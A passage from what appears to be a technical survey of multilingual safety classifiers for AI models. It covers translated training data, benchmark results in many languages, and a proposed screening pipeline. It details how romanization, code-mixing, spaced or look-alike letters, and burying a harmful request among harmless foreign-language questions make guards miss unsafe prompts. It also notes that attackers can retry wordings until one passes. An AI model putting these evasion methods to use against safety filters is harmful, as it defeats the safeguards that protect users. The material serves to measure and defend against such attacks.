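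Translating whole pairs also balances the labels within each subject. If the harmless Chinese data consisted only of small talk, the classifier could still learn that any Chinese text about chemistry is dangerous.

Harmful prompts make up 45% of HaloGuard's English data but only 25% to 36% of the data in the six other language groups, although its developers describe the balance within each language as roughly one to one. One cause is that translation models refuse some harmful prompts, typically 5% to 20% per language. Refusals can't explain most of the gap, because losing 20% of the harmful prompts would only lower an even split to 44%. A developer should count the labels per language after filtering, and drop both prompts in a pair if either translation fails.

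The developers did not translate the disguised versions of prompts, because role-play framings written for English often translate poorly and their labels were less reliable. They did apply formatting and encoding changes to the translated prompts.

### Filtering the translations

Language models tend to translate everything into clean, formal prose. They turn "wat time museum open" into the equivalent of "At what time does the museum open?", so a classifier trained on the translations learns little about how people type. HaloGuard's translation prompt therefore requires the model to name the register and tone of the source before translating, and to keep them.

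Refusals are a more serious problem because they can end up in the data under the wrong label. The developers discovered this when a Swahili refusal passed a keyword filter that covered only English. They replaced the filter with BGE-M3, the embedding model from the codebook method, and 16 standard refusal phrases in several languages. The system drops a translation if its cosine similarity to any of these phrases exceeds 0.72. Real refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and genuine translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so the threshold has a wide margin on both sides. A genuine request to draft a polite "no" might also score high, but losing a few of those does little harm.

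Translation models can also repeat words or phrases over and over in languages they handle poorly. One provider's Yoruba output was repetitive in more than 27% of cases. The developers drop any translation of at least eight words if fewer than 40% of its words are distinct or any two-word sequence occurs four times or more. "The museum the museum the museum the museum opens" fails both tests because only three of its nine words are distinct and "the museum" occurs four times. Thai and Chinese are written without spaces between words, so this filter needs a tool that separates the words first.

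For harmful prompts, another language model checks that the translation preserves the request. This check failed in Amharic, where it rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review had found accurate. The developers turned it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so meaning is checked least in languages with some of the least reliable translations. If a harmful request becomes harmless in translation but keeps its "harmful" label, it trains the classifier to flag harmless Amharic text.

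The back-translation check from *CultureGuard* does not require a model that can judge Amharic. *CultureGuard* used the check to filter training data and discarded every text whose label changed, so an error in the back-translation can discard a good example. Before translation, a language model adapted names, festivals, foods and other cultural references, and several models relabelled the adapted text. *CultureGuard* kept the text only if the majority label matched the original. Some adaptations were superficial, and the language model sometimes returned the text unchanged.

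None of these filters replaces native speakers. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that XSafety's creators had professionals proofread machine translations of 2,800 prompts in two rounds. More than 99% of a random tenth then passed inspection. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, had native speakers correct Google's translations into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, write localised versions and review one another's work. HaloGuard's roughly 780,000 translated prompts are too many to check this way, but a developer can have native speakers read a few hundred in each language.

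### Splitting and auditing the data

The rule that all translations of a prompt go into one data split also applies to its other variants. HaloGuard's developers group each original prompt with its harmless counterpart, its disguised versions and every translation, then assign the whole group to training, tuning or testing. They use a fixed hash, a calculation that always gives the same result for the same group, so rebuilding the dataset doesn't move anything between splits.

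The audit looks for errors that the filters missed. For HaloGuard, these included translations of the instructions instead of the prompt, leftover labels from the translation format, and replies such as "None". Records of each prompt's source, policy, language and twin let a developer trace a recurring error to the step that caused it. For example, if harmless prompts under one policy keep turning into usable instructions for harm, the policy probably needs rewriting.

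The developers also limited how many prompts each language could contribute per subcategory. An earlier build had no such limits, and harmless translations dominated the data and lowered recall in English.

### HaloGuard's results outside English

The smaller HaloGuard model has an average F1 of 86.1 on PolyGuardPrompts, which covers 17 languages, and the larger one has 88.0, compared with 87.1 for the 7B PolyGuard. HaloGuard's developers measured their own models and took PolyGuard's score from its report. They also checked this benchmark at every major training iteration and adjusted the training data in response, so it served partly as a tuning set. PolyGuardPrompts derives largely from WildGuard data, and WildGuard's training prompts were among those the generator imitated. HaloGuard's scores may therefore overstate how well its models handle prompts from other sources.

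The averages also hide large differences between languages:

| Test language | Harmful share of training data in its group | FPR, 0.8B | Recall, 0.8B | FPR, 4B | Recall, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 99.7% | 16.1% | 99.7% |
| Ten other European languages | 26.7% | 16.2% | 99.0% | 12.7% | 98.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 98.6% | 17.6% | 98.1% |
| Arabic | 27.7% | 22.9% | 98.0% | 17.8% | 97.4% |
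| Thai | 30.1% | 62.7% | 91.3% | 52.6% | 88.0% |
| Hindi | 28.7% | 68.5% | 94.2% | 60.7% | 90.7% |

*HaloGuard 1.0* calls its fix for the script shortcut "only partial", partly because it compares these false positive rates with 4.3%, the smaller model's rate on a different set of English benchmarks. On the test used for the other languages, the smaller model's English rate is 22.1%, almost the same as its rates in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic, so a non-Latin script alone no longer seems to raise the rate. But a classifier that flags one in five harmless prompts in any language would annoy most users.

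The model is close to useless as a filter in Hindi and Thai. The published rates imply that about 43% of the test prompts are harmful, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of about 60, compared with the smaller model's 66.2 in Hindi.

The developers blame thin coverage and say that Indic and Southeast Asian languages have the smallest shares of harmful training data, but their own figures show smaller shares for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, for Arabic-script languages and for European languages. A shortage of harmful examples should also make a classifier flag too little. The cause may be the underlying Qwen3.5 model or the test's translations. The multilingual output classifier of Lenin and colleagues, which uses the same model family and test but different training data, is also weakest in Hindi and Thai.

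Thirty of HaloGuard's 46 languages do not appear in this test at all, including Bengali, Tamil, Indonesian and all seven African languages.

### Romanized Hindi

HaloGuard's translation instructions require Hindi in Devanagari, its usual script, and explicitly exclude romanized Hindi mixed with English. This keeps the translations consistent, but it leaves out people who type Hindi in Latin letters, even for harmless requests such as asking about a museum's opening hours. The developers' formatting changes to the translations don't fill this gap, because none of them converts Devanagari to Latin letters.

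A classifier trained this way could miss romanized attacks or flag harmless romanized questions, and the Devanagari results don't show which is more likely. A developer can transliterate both halves of each Hindi pair and add them to the training data, keeping them in the same split as the originals. But automatic transliteration is more regular than people's spelling, so the test needs romanized messages that Hindi speakers typed themselves. *HaloGuard 1.0* acknowledges the wider problem that each translated record is in only one language, which leaves mixed-language attacks only partly covered.

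### Training on 13 languages to cover 100

*CREST* is a classifier with about 0.5 billion parameters, trained on 13 languages and intended to work in 100. It is a fine-tuned version of XLM-R, an encoder pretrained on text in those 100 languages, and it relies on the encoder representing related languages similarly.

To choose the training languages, the developers followed these steps:

1. They translated MultiJail's prompts into all 100 languages.
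2. They ran each translation through XLM-R and averaged the resulting numbers over its tokens.
3. They averaged these lists over all the prompts in a language, which gave one point per language.
4. They grouped the points into eight clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts each point in the cluster with the nearest centre.
5. They picked one to three languages with plenty of data from each cluster.

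The clusters follow XLM-R's representations and only partly match language families. For example, Tamil is grouped with Hindi, and Finnish with Russian and Czech. The choice of eight clusters looks like a judgement call. The paper says it gives "maximal inertia", but inertia measures the spread within clusters and is largest when there is only one cluster.

The 13 languages are English, German, Spanish, Russian, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino. The training data for each is a translation of about 30,000 human-labelled English examples.

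On six test sets, the 0.5B model averages an F1 of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 low-resource languages absent from training. But four of the six sets contain only harmful prompts, so F1 on those depends only on recall. JBB-Behaviors, one of the other two, includes both harmful and harmless requests. If it has equal numbers of each, a model that flagged everything would score 66.7. The 0.5B model scores 78.1 there in English, 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai. All the non-English tests are machine translations, like the training data.

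The developers also trained separate versions on single languages. The version trained on Hindi averaged 85.6 across 15 languages in its cluster, compared with 78.0 for the one trained on Sindhi. On Sindhi, the Hindi version scored 86.1 and the Sindhi version 85.6. On Assamese, the version trained on Assamese did slightly better than the Hindi version, scoring 84.7 against 83.9. Training on a well-resourced related language can therefore work about as well as training on the target language, at least when the target-language data is machine-translated and may be poor.

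Transfer was only somewhat weaker between clusters. On six languages from Hindi's cluster, the Hindi version averaged 86.3 and a Chinese version 82.7. In the East and Southeast Asian cluster, the Chinese version scored less than a point higher.

A version trained on both languages had the highest average in both clusters, which the developers interpret as complementary learning. But its gains come entirely from the four test sets without harmless prompts. On the other two, it never beat the version trained on the cluster's own language, so adding the second language may simply have made the classifier flag more prompts.

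Transfer also doesn't supply local knowledge. On a set of harmful questions about local cultures, the 0.5B model had an F1 of 56.8, which means it caught only about 40% of them. The smaller CREST model, which the developers released, caught about 53%.

### Covering more languages or relying on transfer

Covering many languages leaves less data for each. HaloGuard has an average of about 17,000 prompts per translated language, about 5,000 of them harmful, while CREST has about 30,000 in each of its 13. HaloGuard's results in Hindi and Thai show that including a language in training doesn't ensure an acceptable false positive rate.

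Relying on transfer from other languages makes the most sense when machine translation into the target language is poor, the training data includes a close relative, and the underlying model has already seen plenty of text in the target language. Developers who rely on transfer should still train on several languages, because *CultureGuard* found that training on four or more markedly improved performance in languages absent from training.

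Oppong and colleagues measured how the internal states of assistants shift between harmless and harmful prompts in English, and how much of that shift appears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In their main comparison of three models, less than 10% of the English shift appeared in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%. These findings don't contradict CREST's results, because a classifier trained for the task can use other signals, but they make it risky to assume that a boundary learned in English will hold in Hausa.

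An operator with a limited budget for native speakers should spend it first on a test set of harmful and harmless prompts, because both approaches need one. If a classifier trained on related languages passes the test, the operator can avoid paying for more training data. If it flags too many harmless Hausa prompts, the developer should add more of them to the training data, each paired with a similar harmful one, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat the whole topic as safe.

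## How mixed languages and scripts weaken a classifier

A classifier that works well in both English and Bangla can still fail on a prompt that mixes them, or on Bangla typed in Latin letters. Papers about attacks usually report how often such prompts make an assistant misbehave, but that rate depends on the assistant as well as the classifier. A better way to measure the effect on the classifier is to give it the same prompts in several forms and compare its outputs.

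### The same Bangla prompts in three forms

The most complete test of this kind dates from October 2026. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, collected 10,245 Bangla prompts from six public datasets and prepared each in three forms:

- **Bangla script:** the original text.
- **Romanized:** a translation model rewrote the prompt in Latin letters, with instructions to change only the script.
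- **Mixed:** a translation system rendered the whole prompt in English, Hindi or Urdu, and a second program matched the Bangla words to their translations. The researchers then swapped a random selection of the matched words, about 40% of each prompt on average.

They tested six general language models and three guard models on 2,049 of these items, 1,351 of them unsafe. This is the share of unsafe prompts that each system passed as safe:

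| System | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 46.8% | 60.7% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 55.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% |
| TigerLLM, specialized in Bangla | 47.6% | 49.6% | 67.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
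| IndicGuard, a guard for ten Indic languages | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |

For most systems, romanization weakened detection much more than mixing did. The six language models missed 47.0% of unsafe prompts on average in Bangla script, 49.1% in mixed text and 63.4% in romanized text. PolyGuard and IndicGuard lost only two or three points to mixing, but romanization roughly doubled their misses.

Some of these misses are debatable, because the test counts insults and slurs as unsafe even when the user asks for nothing harmful. The pattern is the same in the most serious category, which does not have this problem. In that category, PolyGuard missed 16% of prompts in Bangla script, 19% in mixed text and 45% in romanized text.

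Llama Guard 3 caught more unsafe prompts after romanization, but its FPR also rose from 1.0% to 19.8%, so it had mainly become more likely to flag any prompt. PolyGuard's recall fell from 67.3% to 39.6% while its FPR rose from 2.3% to 5.6%, so lowering its threshold could not restore the performance it had on Bangla script. IndicGuard's recall also fell, but its FPR fell from 10.6% to 4.7%, so a lower threshold for romanized text might recover some of the lost recall.

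The harm that a missed prompt causes also depends on the assistant. Kabir and colleagues measured how often each language model complied with harmful requests, then calculated how often it would have done so with a guard in front:

| Assistant | Bangla script, no guard | Romanized, no guard | Bangla script, with PolyGuard | Romanized, with PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 53.0% | 20.3% | 32.4% |
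| Command A+ | 32.0% | 17.8% | 20.3% | 11.5% |

PolyGuard missed the same prompts in both rows, but romanization made the system with GPT-4.1 mini more dangerous and the system with Command A+ less dangerous. Command A+ probably couldn't read much of the romanized text. It responded appropriately to only 25% of the merely offensive prompts when they were romanized, compared with 71% when they were in Bangla script. The dangerous combination is an assistant that handles a form of writing better than its classifier does, as GPT-4.1 mini did here.

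### Limits of the Bangla test

The false positive rates are a poor guide to how often a guard would wrongly flag ordinary traffic. Of the 698 harmless test items, 576 are customer-support questions built from negative product reviews with fixed templates. One reads, in translation, "Dissatisfied with the overall durability. How should I ask the seller for help?" A guard that never flags such complaints may still flag harmless questions about medicine or the news.

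This weakness also affects the classifier, likewise called BanglaShield, that Kabir and colleagues trained on their data. It let through at most 1.0% of unsafe prompts in any form, far fewer than any other system tested. But a classifier that had learned only to recognise the complaint templates, and flagged everything else, would miss no unsafe prompts and still have an FPR of only 17.5%. BanglaShield made no errors on the complaints, but its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged roughly one in seven of the other harmless prompts in Bangla script and one in five when they were romanized.

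The mixed prompts are less natural than what people write. In the mixed version of the complaint above, the program replaced the Bangla word for "help" with "for". Bilingual people don't choose words at random, and they usually keep the grammar of one language intact. In their survey *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) call the language that supplies the grammar the matrix language and the one that contributes words the embedded language. Natural mixing might be easier for a classifier because the sentences make sense, or harder because people can also mix in slang.

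The spelling in the romanized prompts is probably too regular, since a single model produced all of them, and nobody checked the converted prompts by hand. The labels come from the categories of the original datasets, which could inflate the number of misses in every form. But the labels can't explain the differences between forms, because every version of a prompt has the same label.

### Training on one form of writing

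Kabir and colleagues also trained versions of their classifier on one form at a time. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four labels (safe, offensive, harmful and severe):

| Test prompts | Trained on Bangla script | Trained on mixed text | Trained on romanized text | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
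| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

A classifier trained on Bangla script works fairly well on mixed text, and vice versa, but neither training set carries over to romanized text. The underlying encoder, MuRIL, was pretrained on pairs of native and transliterated text, so this pretraining was not enough to transfer the safety task between scripts.

The version trained on all three forms did best on each of them. It was also trained on three times as many prompts as the others, although these were versions of the same items. The extra data could explain the small gains on Bangla script and mixed text, but the difference between 39.4 and 84.4 on romanized text is too large to come from that alone.

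These Bangla results suggest that classifiers such as HaloGuard, whose translated Hindi training data is all in Devanagari, may also do worse on romanized Hindi. The loss in Hindi may be smaller, since the Bangla results come from a different encoder and a single training run. But an operator shouldn't assume that a classifier trained on a language's usual script also covers its romanized form.

### English mixed with one other language

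The small effect of mixing in the Bangla test may not apply to guards trained mostly on English. Yang, Dan and colleagues tested MrGuard, their guard that explains its verdicts, and five others on MultiJail prompts that combined English with one other language. They chose two languages because an earlier test set that mixed ten seemed less realistic. These are the F1 scores, with the mixed scores averaged over several languages:

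| Guard | English | Mixed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 98.2 | 96.7 | 1.5 |
| GuardReasoner | 95.4 | 93.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.7 | 77.1 | 3.6 |
| WildGuard | 95.2 | 81.8 | 13.3 |
| DuoGuard | 90.6 | 71.2 | 19.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.7 | 45.6 | 41.1 |

Aegis 2.0 caught about 77% of the English prompts but only about 30% of the mixed ones. On prompts from XSafety, the classifiers ranked in a similar order, but most of the losses were smaller: WildGuard lost 7.0 points and Aegis 2.0 lost 26.9.

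The two guards that reason before giving a verdict had the smallest drop in performance. Reasoning might help by letting a guard restate the request in one language before judging it, but differences in training data could also explain the result. These guards might also be quicker to flag any text that mixes languages, which the test can't rule out because it contains no harmless prompts.

The results also depend on whether the comparison is with English or with the other language. Kumar and colleagues compared eleven systems on English, fully translated and mixed versions of the Aegis test set, using mixed texts from the 2024 guardrail benchmark. The F1 scores include:

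| System | English | Translated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| MD-Judge | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 73.3 | 63.8 | 68.1 |
| Google text moderation | 74.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 |

All of the eleven systems except Google's service did better on mixed text than on full translations. The English that remains in a mixed prompt gives the classifier something it can recognise. Mixing therefore looks harmful compared with English but helpful compared with a language the classifier handles poorly. Kabir and colleagues compared their mixed prompts with Bangla, which probably explains part of the difference between their results and MrGuard's.

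More mixing doesn't necessarily cause more errors. In the Bangla test, the language models lost between 1.5 and 2.0 points of accuracy whether under 38% or over 46% of the words had changed, although this is a narrow range of mixing. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), a benchmark of romanized Indian languages mixed with English, covers a wider range. GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, scored 6.2 points below its baseline with 25% mixing and 8.0 points below it with 75%. These are averages over seven tasks, only one of which is toxicity detection, where most models scored below 50%.

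### A harmful prompt among harmless Vietnamese questions

A mixed-language prompt can also keep each passage in one language. Yang, Dan and colleagues placed each harmful MultiJail prompt among several harmless Vietnamese questions taken from a reading-comprehension dataset. The published example has two general-knowledge questions before the harmful one and two after it. Averaged over the languages of the harmful prompts, the F1 scores were:

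| Guard | Prompt alone | Among Vietnamese questions |
|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 96.5 | 92.4 |
| GuardReasoner | 85.1 | 78.8 |
| WildGuard | 62.8 | 45.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77.1 | 8.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 36.0 | 2.4 |
| DuoGuard | 51.9 | 0.6 |

Llama Guard 3's score corresponds to a recall of about 5%, even though the input still contains the harmful prompt word for word. The same guard lost less than four points when languages alternated within a sentence, so an operator who tests only word-level mixing could miss this weakness.

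However, these results don't show that Vietnamese caused the misses, because the test has no English control. Four harmless English questions might have hidden the prompt just as well. The guards may have judged the whole input by its main subject, which was trivia. To separate the two explanations, a tester could surround the same harmful prompts with Vietnamese questions in one version and with English translations of those questions in another. Each version also needs harmless counterparts to show whether a guard is detecting the harmful part or reacting to the unusual format.

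MrGuard lost more on XSafety, where its score fell from 93.5 to 81.1, so the ability to reason doesn't make a guard immune.

### Mixed prompts that people wrote themselves

All the mixed prompts so far came from software. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India to collect prompts that make image generators produce harmful or culturally inappropriate pictures. Participants could write as they normally do, and many of them mixed English with a local language. The researchers then used Google Translate to put the non-English parts into English and compared the verdicts of two text classifiers:

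| Verdicts | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Unsafe in English, safe when mixed | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Safe in English, unsafe when mixed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Unsafe in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |

Rastogi and colleagues emphasise that ShieldGemma, Google's open guard model, changed its label from unsafe to safe on 2.13% of prompts when languages were mixed. Those prompts were about 39% of all the prompts it had flagged in English. The researchers conclude that mixing languages can get prompts past a filter.

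Verdicts also changed in the opposite direction, which weakens that conclusion. About 32% of the prompts that ShieldGemma flagged when mixed were rated safe in English. The overall share that it flagged fell only from 5.5% to 4.9%, and Perspective API's fell from 20.9% to 20.6%. Mixing made the verdicts less consistent, but on average only slightly more permissive.

The study also doesn't measure recall, because no one labelled the text of each prompt as safe or unsafe. Organisers encouraged participants to write prompts that look harmless but produce a bad picture, so "safe" may often be the correct verdict on the text. One prompt asks for an image of a man holding "igiya", the Hausa word for rope. A classifier flagged the mixed version and passed the English one, which looks like the correction of a false alarm. An attacker, however, can try several wordings and keep one that passes, so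 even random changes in the verdict can be useful to them.

### Lower jailbreak success in romanized text

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 assistants in 12 South Asian languages, and its results seem to contradict the idea that romanization is dangerous. When the assistants had to answer in a fixed JSON format, jailbreaks succeeded 75.5% of the time in native script, 41.6% in romanized text and 48.8% in mixed text. The mixed text combined native-script and romanized lines of the same language, so the study did not test mixing two languages.

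The two findings are compatible because Pattnayak and Chowdhuri measured what assistants do, while Kabir and colleagues measured what classifiers flag. An assistant that can't read a romanized attack may fail to follow it, but a classifier that can't read it lets it through. Command A+, for example, missed 88% of unsafe romanized prompts as a classifier, and as an assistant it complied with fewer unsafe prompts when they were romanized than when they were in Bangla script.

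The lower success rate also doesn't show that the assistants recognised the attacks. The tasks inside the jailbreaks were harmless and used text from Wikipedia, so success meant only that the assistant reported complying despite the attack's wording. The study counted malformed JSON as an abstention. Without the JSON format, nearly every jailbreak succeeded.

Romanization lowered the attack success rate by 64 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and by 9 for GPT-4o, and left it almost unchanged for Sarvam 1, a model specialised in Indian languages. The Sarvam figures need some caution, because its 96% success rate and 85% abstention rate can't both be shares of the same prompts. An operator should test the assistant and the classifier on the same romanized prompts, since a low rate of harmful answers may rise when a better assistant replaces the current one.

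### Why mixing and romanization change the score

Four mechanisms could explain these errors, and more than one can affect the same prompt.

**Diluted cue words.** Classifiers learn that certain words make a prompt more suspicious. Suppose peanut recipes are forbidden and a simple classifier starts every prompt at −2, adds 3 for "peanut" and converts the total to a score with the sigmoid function σ. "How do I make peanut soup?" gets σ(1), or 0.73. If the user writes "Erdnuss", the German word for peanut, and the classifier has learned to add only 0.5 for it, the prompt gets σ(−1.5), or 0.18. Real classifiers also use context, but changing one word can still change the verdict. In an example from Rastogi and colleagues, the verdict on a prompt changed from safe to unsafe when "mosque" replaced "masjid".

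This mechanism would explain why random swapping has a small average effect. A program that replaces 40% of the words often leaves the decisive word unchanged, and sometimes it replaces a word the classifier doesn't recognize with an English word it does recognize. The average may therefore understate the effect of an attacker who chooses the words deliberately.

Harmless text around a prompt can also dilute the cues. A classifier that rated each token and averaged the ratings would give a harmful question of 8 tokens, each rated 0.9, a score of 0.9. Adding 40 harmless tokens rated 0.05 each would lower the score to 0.19. Guard models don't compute a plain average, but Llama Guard 3's collapse among the Vietnamese questions suggests that something similar can happen.

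**Unfamiliar tokens.** Romanization replaces nearly every token that a classifier learned in the native script, while mixing leaves many of them in place. This fits the training results in Bangla, where safety training carried over to mixed text but not to romanized text. Romanized words also have no fixed spelling, and each variant can split into different tokens. Kabir and colleagues point out that the Latin spelling loses distinctions that Bangla script preserves, such as vowel length. For example, "din" can mean either "day" or "poor" in romanized Bangla. Some romanized words also look like English ones, such as "main", which Hindi speakers often type for "I".

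Romanization can sometimes help too. According to the survey by Gupta and colleagues, 2024 research found that adding romanized text to a prompt can improve a model's performance on languages written in non-Latin scripts, because Latin letters better suit its mostly English vocabulary. The effect probably depends on how much romanized text the model saw in training. *IndicJR* attributes the differences in its results largely to tokenization, but the correlations it reports are only about 0.3 in size, enough to account for roughly a tenth of the variation.

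**One language may dominate the representation.** A model may represent a mixed sentence mainly in terms of its dominant language and give too little weight to words from the other one. Gupta and colleagues describe models that unexpectedly revert to English when they process mixed text, and encoders whose deeper layers blur the points where the language changes. A classifier could then interpret an English sentence containing one Swahili noun as having an unclear object. None of the classifier tests isolates this mechanism. In the Bangla test, inserting English words lowered the language models' macro-F1 by about as much (2.6 points) as inserting Hindi (2.2) or Urdu (1.8) words.

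**Harmful meaning can be spread over several parts of a prompt.** A prompt might ask in English for a soup recipe and add in French that the main ingredient should be peanuts. Neither sentence is forbidden alone, so a classifier has to combine them to recognise the request. It can fail if it understands only one of the languages, or if the system splits the prompt by language and scores each part separately. The test with Vietnamese questions doesn't cover this case because the harmful request there stays in one piece, so a screen that scored every sentence separately could do well on that test and still miss the request for peanut soup.

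## Catching attacks in mixed-language prompts

A classifier that misses a mixed-language prompt may still catch a cleaned, divided or translated version of it. The procedure below produces these versions, scores them and combines the scores. In the example, the operator again forbids peanut recipes, and the scores are invented. One user asks in English for a soup recipe and adds in romanized Hindi that the main ingredient should be peanuts. Another makes the same English request but adds in romanized Hindi that the soup must not contain peanuts.

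| Step | Forbidden request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "A s o u p recipe please. Mukhya samagri moongphali honi chahiye." | "A s o u p recipe please. Usmein moongphali nahin honi chahiye." |
| 1. Normalize characters | "s o u p" becomes "soup" | the same |
| 2. Identify language and script by span | English, then Hindi in Latin letters | the same |
| 3. Restore romanized text | "मुख्य सामग्री मूंगफली होनी चाहिए।" | "उसमें मूंगफली नहीं होनी चाहिए।" |
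| 4. Score the whole prompt | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 5. Score each part | 0.05 and 0.30 | 0.05 and 0.25 |
| 6. Score an English rendering | "A soup recipe please. The main ingredient should be peanuts." 0.95 | "A soup recipe please. It must not contain peanuts." 0.20 |
| 7. Combine: flag if any score reaches 0.8 | flag | pass |

Neither sentence of the forbidden request breaks the rule on its own, so each scores low when checked separately. The classifier in this example also handles Hindi too poorly to connect the two sentences, and it catches the request only in the English translation.

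Much of the evidence for these steps comes from tests of language identification or of long English documents. Only X-Guard's test of the rendering step used harmful mixed-language prompts.

### Normalizing characters

The same letter can reach a classifier in several encodings. NFKC, a standard conversion for Unicode text, turns full-width and other variant letters into ordinary ones. It leaves a Cyrillic "о" inside an English word unchanged, so the system also needs a table of look-alike letters. Applying that table to every letter would corrupt Russian text. A safer rule replaces a look-alike only when the rest of the word is in Latin letters. Removing invisible characters also requires care, because ordinary Persian spelling uses one of them.

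In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) altered text that four widely used language identifiers had recognised almost perfectly. When they put spaces between the letters of English words, three of the identifiers scored an F1 of 0 and the fourth scored 0.12. Replacing letters with look-alikes did much less harm. Most identifiers stayed above 0.9 in Czech and Slovak, although one fell to 0.54 in English. Removing accents from Czech, Slovak and Vietnamese left most scores above 0.80.

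Rejoining spaced letters therefore looks like the most valuable repair, at least for the steps that depend on knowing the language. An attack classifier may react differently, and Meta says Prompt Guard 2's tokenizer already resists inserted spaces. The repair can also garble harmless text, such as a list of quiz answers typed as "A B D C". The assistant should still receive the original prompt, because normalization can alter code, passwords and names.

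### Why one language label per prompt fails

Routing each prompt to a specialist classifier fails on mixed text because the identifier returns one label for a prompt that has two languages. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, measured how often several methods name exactly the right set of languages. Their test has eight language pairs, including romanized Hindi and Nepali mixed with English:

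| Method | Mixed text | Single-language text |
|---|---|---|
| GlotLID, one label | 0% | 97% |
| GlotLID, always two labels | 20% | 0% |
| GlotLID with MaskLID | 30% | 76% |
| New method, balanced setting | 54% | 88% |
| New method, tuned for mixed text | 67% | 4% |

The first row has a zero because a single label can't name both languages. GlotLID's label was one of the two correct languages 87% of the time, but a router using that label would send the prompt to a classifier that may not handle the other language. An attacker can also influence the label by adding harmless text in one language until that language dominates.

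Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025), in *DIVERS-Bench*, found much the same in text where people had mixed languages naturally. They took the two most likely languages from each identifier. The best result was for Basque and Spanish, where both languages were correct in 16% of texts, and most results were close to zero. The identifiers often detected one of the languages, and were strongly biased towards dominant ones such as English.

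Part of the problem is that language identifiers are trained on whole sentences and do poorly on single words. In tests by Radoła and colleagues, GlotLID gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for a sentence but only 0.31 for a word. It labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. MaskLID, an earlier method, depends on these word scores. It finds the dominant language, removes the words that fit it, and identifies what remains. If it removes too many words, too little of the second language is left to recognise.

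The new method starts with an identifier that has also been trained on single words, which raises the average probability for a word to 0.50. It then labels all the words together. In simplified form, it looks for the labels that maximise

total of the word scores − penalty × number of languages used

Suppose "the" scores 5 for English and 1 for Norwegian, while "same" and "lady" each score 3 for English and 4 for Norwegian. The penalty is 3. Labelling each word separately gives 5 + 4 + 4 − 6 = 7, and labelling the whole phrase English gives 5 + 3 + 3 − 3 = 8. The method therefore chooses English, although two of the three words score slightly higher for Norwegian.

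Even this method correctly identifies both languages in only about half of mixed texts, and it takes roughly 0.3 seconds per sentence on a desktop computer. The test covers only pairs of languages written in the Latin alphabet.

Script is easier to identify than language because every character's code shows which script it belongs to, so a filter can detect a switch from Latin letters to Devanagari without a model. But many languages share a script. *ILID* (2025), a study of Indian languages, reports lower identification accuracy for those that do, such as Hindi, Marathi and Maithili. Some sentences have no single correct language label. Tichý and Libovický give the example of "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak.

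An operator should therefore use span labels only to guide restoring and translation, and should send the whole prompt to a multilingual classifier regardless of the labels.

### Restoring romanized text

A screening system can convert a romanized prompt back to its usual script before the classifier scores it. Judging by the Bangla test, perfect conversion would nearly halve PolyGuard's misses on romanized prompts. For Llama Guard 3, it would slightly increase misses but remove most false alarms.

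Similar losses occur in other tasks. *Script Gap* (2025) tested five language models on the same health messages in native and romanized script, and the models scored 5.4 points lower on average on the romanized versions. This supports restoring the script, although sorting health messages is a different task from detecting attacks. None of these comparisons tested models on text that a program had converted back to native script, so they show what perfect restoration could achieve, without the errors that restoration adds.

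Restoring romanized text first requires recognising its language. When Tichý and Libovický converted Bulgarian, Macedonian, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian into Latin letters, three of the four language identifiers scored 0 for all five. The fourth reached 0.76 for Russian and 0.68 for Bulgarian. But on social-media text that mixed romanized Hindi with English, Radoła and colleagues' method labelled individual words with an F1 of 0.80 when set to expect two languages. An operator should choose an identifier with labels for romanized forms, or try restoring doubtful text into the few languages that its users commonly romanize.

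Converting between romanized and native script doesn't need a large model. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) describes a model with 60 million parameters and a dataset of 2.7 million pairs of romanized and native text. The model needs that much data because people spell the same phrase in many ways, depending on their habits, how they hear the words and how fast they type.

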